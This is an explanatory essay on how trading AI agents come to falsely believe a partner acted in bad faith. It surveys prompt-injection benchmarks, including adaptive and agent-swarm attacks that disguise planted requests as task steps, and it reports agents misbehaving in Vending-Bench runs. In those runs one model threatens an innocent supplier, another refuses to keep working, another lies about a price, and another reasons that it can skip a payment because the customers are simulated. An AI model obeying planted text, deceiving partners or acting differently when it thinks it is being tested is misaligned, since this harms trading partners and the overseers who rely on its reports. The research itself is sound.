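A model that resists planted orders may still accept forged authority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as the company's most robust yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. But the model accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

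### One attempt and many

A single attempt now rarely works against the strongest models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures from August 2026. Instructions hidden in material such as emails, webpages and files succeeded in 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version.

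Attackers succeed much more often when they can revise their text and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 web-browsing tasks and gave the attacker up to 64 attempts at each. The original planted text worked on at most 4% of the tasks for any model. After revising it in response to the agent's behaviour, the attacker succeeded on 31% of the tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

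Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and could look up one another's best attempts (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). In each of 100 scenarios, the target was doing a job for a user, such as booking a tutoring session. The planted text was meant to make it do something harmless but unrelated, such as logging someone's blood pressure. Gemini 4 Argon resisted best of the seven models tested, but the attackers still succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within the maximum of 320. Against each of the other six models, they eventually succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, so a finished product might do better.

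The attacker's skill mattered as well as its persistence. Kurakin and colleagues got those results against Gemini 4 Argon by using the same model as the attacker, while weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts. The stronger attacker was better at making the planted request look like a necessary part of the user's task. Tests that use current models as attackers may therefore underestimate the risk from future models.

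The table lists some of these results alongside two for older Claude models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat. The tests differ in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

| Model and test | First attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
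| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, web browsing (*BrowseSafe++*) | 2.1% | 30.7% within 64 |
| GPT-5.5, web browsing (*BrowseSafe++*) | 0.5% | 65.2% within 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, unrelated actions (Kurakin and colleagues) | not reported | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 |

The first row shows that the success rate of one attempt isn't enough to calculate the risk of repeated attacks. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but this happened only 63% of the time. Attacks probably fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others. If so, Cedar might do better to try another document than to keep rewriting the one that failed.

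The success of an attack also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. Newer models can also be vulnerable in unfamiliar settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents on physical tasks and found that planted text worked 82% to 91% of the time across five configurations of models from the GPT-6 family. No model asked for confirmation before acting. These percentages match 9 or 10 successes out of 11, so the samples were probably very small.

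*BrowseSafe++* also separates attacks on the agent's answer from attacks that try to change something in the application the agent is using. Against Sonnet 5, attacks on the answer succeeded on 41% of tasks and attacks on the application on 8%. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. Cedar might therefore find it easier to get a false statement about Birch into the agent's report than to make the agent seize the deposit. If the agent later relies on that report, it may still seize the deposit. But a false answer doesn't prove that the agent believes it, since the agent may just be repeating words that the planted text told it to include.

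### A Stag Hunt with inverted moves

Attackers can also misrepresent what another agent has done. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied something similar in the Stag Hunt, a game about whether people trust each other enough to cooperate. In this version, players who chose to hunt a stag got 4 points if enough players joined the hunt and 0 if not, while players who chose to hunt a hare alone always got 2.

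Each of seven language models played in groups of its own copies. The players chose in turn, and each could see the earlier choices with a one-sentence reason for every choice. For some players, the simulator reversed the choice before anyone else saw it and had the model write a new reason to match. Nobody told the other players that this could happen.

In the main comparison, at least three of the five players had to choose Stag for the hunt to succeed. Liu and colleagues counted how often that many players originally chose Stag, and how often the hunt succeeded after the reversals.

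| Players whose choices the simulator reversed | Success by original choices | Success after the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (20%) | 97% | 97% |
| 4 in 5 (80%) | 78% | 12% |

Most of the drop to 12% follows directly from the reversed choices rather than from a collapse of trust, because the simulator carried out the reversed choices as well as misreporting the original ones. If all five players choose Stag and the simulator reverses three of them, only two hunters turn up and the hunt fails, whatever anyone believes. A reversed Stag choice is therefore an execution error rather than a perception error.

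The drop from 97% to 78% is closer to a measure of how the players reacted, because it counts what they chose. A player who had seen only Stag choices was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag than one who had seen none. However, Liu and colleagues did not run the five-player game without any reversals, so there is no clean baseline. They leave to future work the purer test, in which players' real choices are carried out but the reports of them are false.

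Even that test would not measure retaliation, because a player can abandon the hunt without thinking that anyone is hostile. Hare is the safe choice for anyone who doubts that enough others will join in, whatever their reasons for staying away.

### One liar among four scouts

An agent has a chance to catch a lie when several sources describe the same events. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take. It couldn't see the world it was deciding about, so it relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts reported on overlapping parts of the world, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

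As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Alder's agent could try the same kind of cross-checking if the scanner, the warehouse staff and the haulage company all kept records of Birch's deliveries, but not if it had only one record.

Anthropic also tested for the opposite error, in which an agent dismisses a true report because it conflicts with what everyone else seems to know. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while each fact favouring the better one was known to only one agent. To choose well, agents had to share what only they knew, and the others had to believe them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts got nearly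 every case right.

Anthropic points out that making agents more suspicious would help with the first problem but worsen the second. If Alder's agent rejected every claim with only one source, Cedar could not deceive it with a single forged email. But the agent would also ignore an honest warehouse worker who was the only person to see Birch's driver steal a crate.

Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so better judgement can reduce both kinds of error. A general instruction to trust others less cannot reduce both, and it might make Alder's agent doubt Birch instead of Cedar. Anthropic compares this with human institutions, which make trust depend on the circumstances. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. By the same logic, Alder's agent should give less weight to a claim about Birch from Birch's competitor.

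### From a successful attack to a belief in hostility

These studies count lost battles, safety violations, unwanted actions, false answers and poor decisions, but none measures how often an attack makes an agent believe that another party is hostile. To start a conflict, Cedar has to make the agent believe a false account, and the agent then has to conclude that Birch acted deliberately and retaliate. Suppose the first step works 34% of the time, as the attacks on Gemini 4 Argon did. Cedar then succeeds in 8.5% of cases if each of the other two steps follows half the time, and in fewer than 1 in 1,000 if each follows 5% of the time.

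Even the 34% may not apply here. A false claim about Birch may be easier to plant than an order, because it contains no instruction that the agent could refuse. But Alder's agent may have invoices, delivery records and a reply from Birch that contradict the claim.

A direct test would show one copy of an agent the true record of a cooperative act, and show another copy the same record after an attack. Both copies would then estimate how likely it was that the partner had defected, and had done so on purpose. The difference between their estimates would be the attack's effect on belief. The experimenters could measure retaliation separately by letting each copy choose whether to ask for an explanation, withhold its own goods or seize a deposit. They could also test for attribution errors by leaving the record of a real accident intact and planting only a false motive, such as a forged email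 in which Birch's manager says the truck never broke down.

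## Tests of invented, misread and unfamiliar observations

Alder's agent can form a false belief about Birch without Cedar's involvement. Comparing the agent's report with its inputs would expose a hallucinated or misparsed observation, but not an error caused by distribution shift. In that case, the agent reads every message correctly but misjudges Birch because no honest supplier in its training behaved as Birch does.

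An agent can misparse observations in many ways, because it observes nearly everything through software. A haulage firm whose server runs on Singapore time will record a delivery made in Britain at 5 p.m. on a winter Friday as 1 a.m. on Saturday. A database may return only the first 100 rows of a log when the crate's entry is in row 101, and a screenshot may cut off the column with the signature. The agent may take a tool's report of a lost connection to mean that nothing was delivered, or rely on a stock check from the morning, before the truck arrived. In most of these cases, the agent mistakes a missing record of a delivery for evidence that there was no delivery.

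### Vending-Bench

An out-of-date stock check led to a strange accusation in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson are founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents cope with long tasks. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and went bankrupt if it couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. It found suppliers with a search engine and ordered from them by email. A second program, the sub-agent, followed the agent's instructions to stock the machine, collect the cash and set the prices.

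GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated customers' purchases from the price, the weather and the day. Each action moved the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, but it could save notes and search them. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person also did the task once, for five hours, with the same instructions.

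When an agent placed an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, agents tended to assume the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. But the goods could still arrive later that day, in which case the sub-agent reported an error. The email was accurate, but the agent had treated an expected delivery as a completed one. It could have fixed the problem by waiting for the email confirming delivery, or by checking the storeroom again that evening.

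Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, checked its stock once, before the products arrived. It concluded that the supplier, Adrian Everett, had charged its account and sent nothing, although he had sent the goods. Haiku then emailed him every day, cutting its notice of legal action from 30 days to eventually one second. It called his response "DELIBERATELY EVASIVE" and demanded $30,926.50: a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. Later it told the sub-agent to prepare a small claims case and a media campaign against him, but the sub-agent could do neither because its tools covered only the vending machine.

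Haiku first made a perception error by failing to see the delivery, then inferred hostile intent and retaliated with threats. It based all of this on a stock check that was almost worthless as evidence, because goods that aren't due yet are missing whether or not the supplier is honest. Suppose that one supplier in 100 is a thief, and that half of all honest deliveries arrive after the morning check. By Bayes' rule, an empty storeroom then raises the probability of theft only from 1% to 2%. If 2% of honest deliveries are still missing a day later, a second empty storeroom would raise it to 34%. Haiku never checked again, so on day 77 it had no more evidence against Everett than on the first day.

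Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than any other model, but its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, also ended in an accusation. It assumed that its orders had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the run. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and announced that it had closed the business. The simulation kept deducting the $2 daily fee from its account. Sonnet first called this an unauthorised charge, then addressed a report to the FBI's internet crime centre about automated theft through a compromised vending machine. It counted $24 as stolen, which was twelve days of fees, and claimed the other $476 was under attack. When the simulator prompted it to carry on, it refused, saying it had surrendered all its assets to the FBI.

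Sonnet's run combines misreading with invention. The fee was real, and Sonnet read the amount correctly. But nothing in its inputs showed a break-in, and it had not surrendered anything to anyone.

Other runs went wrong without an accusation, as the traces that Backlund and Petersson describe show.

| Run | What the model came to believe | Whom it blamed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | the supplier kept its money | the supplier | sent threats for months |
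| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortest run | criminals were taking the daily fee | unknown hackers | wrote to the FBI and stopped work |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second shortest run | the machine was in a bad location | nobody | looked for a new site |
| o3-mini, worst run | the goods had arrived when they were in transit | nobody | looked for someone to fix the problem, then forgot how to use its tools |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | it had almost no money left | nobody | gave up with about half its money unspent |
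| Gemini 2.0 Flash | the business had failed | nobody | stopped, then recovered |

More than 800 messages after declaring the business dead, Gemini 2.0 Flash reread a delivery email and noticed from the date that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked and made some sales. Haiku could have found the evidence that would have cleared Everett just as easily.

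Backlund and Petersson chose these traces as illustrations and did not count accusations, so the traces can't be used to calculate how often a misreading leads to an accusation. They also checked whether the models failed because they ran out of memory, and found little sign of it. Haiku's runs stopped making sales after 8 days on average, but its memory wouldn't have been full until day 32. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

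### How newer models do

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the test that runs for a simulated year. Suppliers can quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. An agent that suspects everyone or no one should therefore lose money. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The 2025 models all eventually stopped selling, but the best current ones work at a steady rate all year.

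GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 on this test. Andon Labs puts a strong human strategy at about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score doesn't measure how much of this gap comes from misplaced suspicion, because an agent also loses money by trusting a cheat, paying too much or letting the machine run empty.

Claude Fable 5.2 made less profit in a vending-machine test partly because of its suspicion, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Andon Labs. It finished twelfth with $9,628, against $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details of the original paper, such as each product's price elasticity. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, took customers' complaints for test questions, and doubted that its trading partners were real. It placed only small orders, which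 didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs blames caution for only part of the poor result.

These suspicions were partly correct, because Andon Labs had built failing suppliers and refund demands into the simulation. But an agent that was equally suspicious in a real market would wrongly infer hostile intent, since most real bankruptcies are not aimed at the customer.

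Knowing that it is in a simulation can also make a model treat others worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the model reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), state that models behave differently in simulation and suggest more realistic simulations or real-world testing. If a model has recognised a test, a low rate of false accusations in that test is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a real supplier.

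Newer models still get facts wrong. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that models "misremember prices all the time". To separate mistakes from lies, the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 lied by this standard. It paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, and thirteen steps later told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price.

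The supplier couldn't have applied Andon Labs' rule, because it saw only the email. A model that had honestly confused the price it asked for with the price it paid could have sent the same email. A supplier that later learns the real price can't tell from the email whether the agent lied or made a mistake, and if it treats every wrong price as a lie, it will accuse some honest agents.

Agents can respond very differently to an act even when they see it correctly. In the Arena version of Andon Labs' test, several models run competing machines at the same location. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a round in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to the simulated management,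 calling the move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus cut its own price to $2.14, Sol complained to the management and demanded a penalty or disqualification.

### Why a rate per question is not a rate per interaction

Developers and researchers often publish hallucination rates, but these can't be used directly as false alarm rates for a trading agent.

One reason is that the rate depends on the questions. In its April 2025 system card for o3, a model now long out of date, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% on a set of questions about people and 51% on a set of hard factual questions. Both tests also required the model to recall facts from memory, whereas Alder's agent can read the delivery record.

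The rate also depends on what the tester counts. Suppose an agent summarises a long file on Birch in 30 claims, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being invented. The chance that the summary contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The same agent would score 1% in a test that counts claims and 26% in one that counts summaries. Summaries of longer documents contain more claims, so the rate per summary rises even if the agent reads each line just as carefully.

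A week of trade with Birch involves many readings of emails, invoices, stock levels and tool output. Let h be the chance of an error in one reading and n the number of readings in a week. Most errors won't make Birch look guilty, so let r be the share that do. Let u be the share of those that no later check corrects before the agent responds. If errors are independent, the chance that Alder's agent wrongly believes Birch defected that week is

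1 − (1 − h × r × u)^n.

With h = 1% and n = 50, the agent makes at least one error in 39% of weeks. If a tenth of its errors incriminate Birch and half of those go uncorrected, it forms a false belief about Birch in 2.5% of weeks. That is far below 39% but still two and a half times the 1% error rate per reading. Always looking twice might reduce the uncorrected share, u, to 5%, which would cut the weekly figure to 0.25% without any improvement in the model.

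Run length matters for the same reason. A year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs, so an agent that misreads something once in 1,000 messages will do so three to six times in a run. One error may also lead to others. If the agent writes "Birch kept our money in March" in its notes, it will reread that sentence before every later decision, which may affect all its later dealings with Birch.

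### Distribution shift

An agent's false alarm rate can also change when the agent stays the same. Let x be what the agent observes about a delivery, and let y be 1 if the supplier defected and 0 if not. The pairs (x, y) follow a distribution P in testing and a distribution Q in real use. If P and Q differ, there is a distribution shift.

The probability of a pair (x, y) is P(y) × P(x | y), where y is whether the other agent was honest (y = 0) or defected, and x is what the observing agent sees. A change in P(y) alone is a change in the base rate, which affects how far to trust an alarm but not the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate can change if P(x | y = 0) changes, because honest deliveries then look different.

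An agent's overall false-alarm rate depends on the mix of honest deliveries it receives. If type k makes up a share w_k of them and the agent raises a false alarm on a fraction a_k of that type, the overall rate is the sum of w_k × a_k. Suppose Alder's agent wrongly suspects 0.5% of honest deliveries by road and 60% of those by sea. In testing, 99% of honest deliveries came by road and the rest by sea, so the measured rate was about 1.1%. If Birch then moves its foundry overseas and half of Alder's honest deliveries start coming by sea, the rate rises to about 30%. Even a very large test with the same mix of deliveries would still have given about 1.1%.

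The false alarm rates in testing and in use can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of honest deliveries. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of cases under the two distributions. In the example, the change in the mix alone makes the distance at least 0.49, and the rate rose by 0.29. If a partner's deliveries look nothing like those in the test, the distance can reach 1, and the limit then allows any false alarm rate in use.

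A claim that an agent is robust always refers to some set of changes. Li and colleagues tested teams of learning agents, including under attack, and defined robustness as average reward over a chosen set of disturbances. In one test, they ran 50 variations of physical properties such as mass and speed and reported the worst result. Teams that cooperated better in normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Success in ordinary trade is therefore a poor guide to how agents will behave under a large shift.

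Li and colleagues trace some failures to state aliasing, in which the agent doesn't distinguish between similar histories that call for different responses. For example, Alder's agent sees the same empty loading dock on Friday evening whether there was a broken truck or a theft. They also measure resilience separately, as the ability to recover from a bad starting point once the disturbance has ended. An agent can have one without the other. For Alder and Birch, resilience would mean returning to normal trade after a false accusation.

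### Working with strangers

Partners cause many such shifts. Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. These agents can develop arbitrary conventions that a new partner hasn't learned.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players must pull the same one of ten levers without talking to each other. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. If each pair settles on its lever at random, two players from different pairs match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can single out.

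The researchers then studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that had trained together scored about 24 points out of 25. When agents from separate runs of the same training method played together, they scored less than 3. A hint that one agent meant as "keep this card" could lead the other to play it. Someone who saw only the moves might well have concluded that one player was sabotaging the game.

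Hu and colleagues randomly relabelled equivalent things during training, such as the colours of the cards, so that conventions based on the labels stopped working. This raised the score with strangers to about 15, and to about 22 when combined with another training technique.

Agents trained by self-play also have trouble working with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, paired agents with humans in a game based on *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did much worse with humans than with agents like themselves, while agents trained with a model of human play did better with humans. The driving models in the first section, which had learned American and Indian rules for ambulances, got in each other's way for much the same reason.

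None of these players had anything to gain from harming a partner, so the experiments measure failed coordination rather than false accusations. In trade, the partner might really be a thief, and an agent that doesn't know the partner's conventions may take odd behaviour as a sign of theft. If Alder tested its agent only with copies of that agent, the agent would encounter no unfamiliar conventions, and the measured false alarm rate would probably be too low.

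Researchers on ad hoc teamwork, a field that Stone, Kaminka and colleagues named in 2010, try to build agents that can work with partners they have never met. A common approach is to give the agent a list of partner types and have it infer the partner's type from its behaviour. This causes problems when the partner fits none of the listed types.

Suppose Alder's agent considers only two types of supplier. Reliable suppliers make up 95% of the market and send an incomplete order 2% of the time, while thieves make up 5% and do so 90% of the time. Birch is honest but always ships in two halves, on Tuesday and Friday. After Tuesday's half-order, the agent is 70% sure that Birch is a thief, and after a second one the next Tuesday, it is 99% sure. The agent reasoned correctly, but its list of types left out honest suppliers who ship in halves. If it had allowed a 1% chance of that type, it would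 be 80% sure after two weeks that Birch is a thief. More usefully, it would have had a reason to check what arrived on Friday.

### Confidence in unfamiliar cases

Many models become more certain when they face something unfamiliar. A simple classifier computes a score s and turns it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose Alder's agent has learned the score s = 2(d − 3) for a delivery that is d days late, from records of deliveries at most a week late. It puts the probability of theft at 12% after two days and 88% after four. When a ship is three weeks late, the score is 36, and the agent puts the chance of innocence below one in a quadrillion. It is more certain about this delay than about any in its records.

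Larger networks have the same weakness. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that in a common kind of neural network built from straight-line pieces, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. Requiring 80% confidence before seizing Birch's deposit therefore offers no protection from an agent like this.

Training can encourage overconfidence in language models, even though they don't compute suspicion from a single score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can't lower a model's score, so training that raises its test scores also teaches it to guess. If tests deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than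 80% sure, which is the same threshold Alder's agent has for seizing Birch's deposit. An agent that learned to guess without any penalty would tend to name a culprit when it should say it doesn't know.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate program could warn the agent when an input is unlike its training data. The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that image and text classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so low confidence can serve as a warning. This works on average, but it would fail on the three-week voyage, where the classifier is most confident.

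Another idea is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is and flag improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

Researchers usually score a detector by how often it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. In OpenOOD v1.5, a large 2023 comparison of detectors for image classifiers, typical scores on the hardest image collection were 75% to 80% when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones and 85% to 95% when they were very different.

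Even an imperfect detector could prevent many false accusations if a warning leads to a question rather than a reprisal. An agent might receive 10,000 honest deliveries, 100 of them by sea, and wrongly suspect 60 of those 100. With a detector that flags 95% of the sea deliveries and 5% of the rest, the agent would send 590 enquiries. The detector would miss five sea deliveries, and the agent would wrongly suspect about three suppliers instead of 60. But Alder would have to measure that 95% on examples of unfamiliar deliveries, and the next one may be unfamiliar in a different way. A late ship and a late truck produce the same form with the same columns, so a detector trained on strange-looking documents would flag neither.

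## Measurements of shared errors among copies of a model

To guard against a misreading, Alder could have another agent check the same delivery record, and several more vote on it, before its own agent seizes Birch's deposit. This helps only if the extra agents make different mistakes from the first one, and copies of the same model mostly make the same mistakes.

### Why copies err together

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Firms that buy the same product also tend to give it similar instructions, and agents that check the same delivery read the same record.

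A language model turns its input into a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same input have the same probabilities and differ only in the random draw. If the model gives "stolen" a probability of 99%, nearly every copy will write "stolen". If it gives 50%, the copies will split, and Alder can at least see that the record is unclear. Copies are therefore worst at catching the errors the model makes most confidently.

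Differences in context make copies diverge more than random sampling does. One copy may have read a month of friendly emails from Birch, while another has seen only the delivery record. Copies can also have different points of view, because one works for Alder and the other for Birch.

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments showed that copies of a model can make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". None of these choices was an error. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

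### A simple model of shared error

Suppose k copies check an honest delivery, and each has a chance a of raising a false alarm. With probability r, all the copies share one draw, so they are either all right or all wrong. Otherwise they err independently. The chance that all k raise a false alarm is

P(all err) = r × a + (1 − r) × a^k.

In this model, r is also the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The table uses a = 1%. Its last column is for the earlier market, in which suppliers steal 0.5% of deliveries and each agent catches 95% of thefts, under the assumption that correct alarms are as correlated between copies as false ones.

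| r | Chance that five copies all accuse an honest supplier | Chance that a theft is real when two copies both report it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 98% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 110 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 32% |

Alder needs to be 80% sure before it seizes the deposit, and a single alarm makes it 32% sure. A second alarm from a copy is enough only if r is about 0.1 or less. Adding more copies doesn't help much, because the term r × a doesn't depend on k.

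In the model, four of the five copies reporting a theft while one disagrees is much stronger evidence than a unanimous vote, because the disagreement shows that the copies judged independently, and four independent false alarms are extremely unlikely. Real copies don't switch so neatly between sharing all their errors and sharing none, but Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, find a milder version of this effect in a more realistic model. If voters share their errors more on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a case is good.

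One can also express r as an equivalent number of independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the result of a vote among n correlated voters varies as much as the result of a vote among n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.5 a thousand copies count as no more than two independent voters.

### How much a copy adds in practice

Correlations measured between copies of the same model are at the high end of the table. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes tests in which models rated the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between a model's repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten such ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

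Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested whether larger teams of copies make better estimates. They gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies. For a typical model, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.91. The error of a team of 30 was only 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If the copies' errors had been independent, and too high as often as too low, it would have been 74% to 79% lower.

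After two rounds in which the copies read one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. So if Alder's agents discussed Birch's delivery before voting, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Making the random draws more varied didn't help either, changing a team's error by about 1% at most.

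Li and Hai's experiment is closer to Alder's yes-or-no decision. They had each of 28 models vote several times on whether to approve or reject the same item, such as a factual claim or a computer program. A majority vote of three copies was barely more accurate than one copy.

Li and Hai assume that a hidden score lies behind each vote, and they estimate the correlation ρ between two voters' scores. Between copies, ρ averaged 0.84, with a median of 1.00. This is a different measure from r, so it can't go into the table above. But Li and Hai derive a limit from it. If each voter is right with probability p, a majority vote is still wrong with probability

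Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

however many voters there are, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a single voter is wrong 20% of the time. With ρ = 0.84, an unlimited number of voters would still be wrong 18% of the time. With ρ = 0.6, which is about the average that Li and Hai measured between openly available models from different families, they would be wrong 14% of the time.

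### Different models share errors too

Using models from several companies reduces error somewhat. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, and mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies. However, no mixture did better than its most accurate model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared different models, not copies of one model. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

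Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, today's best models make fewer errors than those in the study, but when one is wrong, a second is less likely to disagree.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of votes among different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which model was right.

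*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) covers a task more like Alder's. Three different models judged whether events had happened. Voting improved accuracy by about 1 percentage point, but would have improved it by about 9 if the models' errors had been independent. The models often failed together because the evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Alder would have the same problem if it showed three companies' models the same faulty delivery log.

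Errors appear to overlap even more in forecasts of events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

### The dispute over baselines

Spiro's correlations are weaker evidence of shared misjudgments than they seem. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Every forecaster's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, and this alone makes the errors correlated. If half the answers are "yes" and two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each question, their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The models did much better than random guessing and may well share real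 misjudgments, but the correlation alone doesn't show how many.

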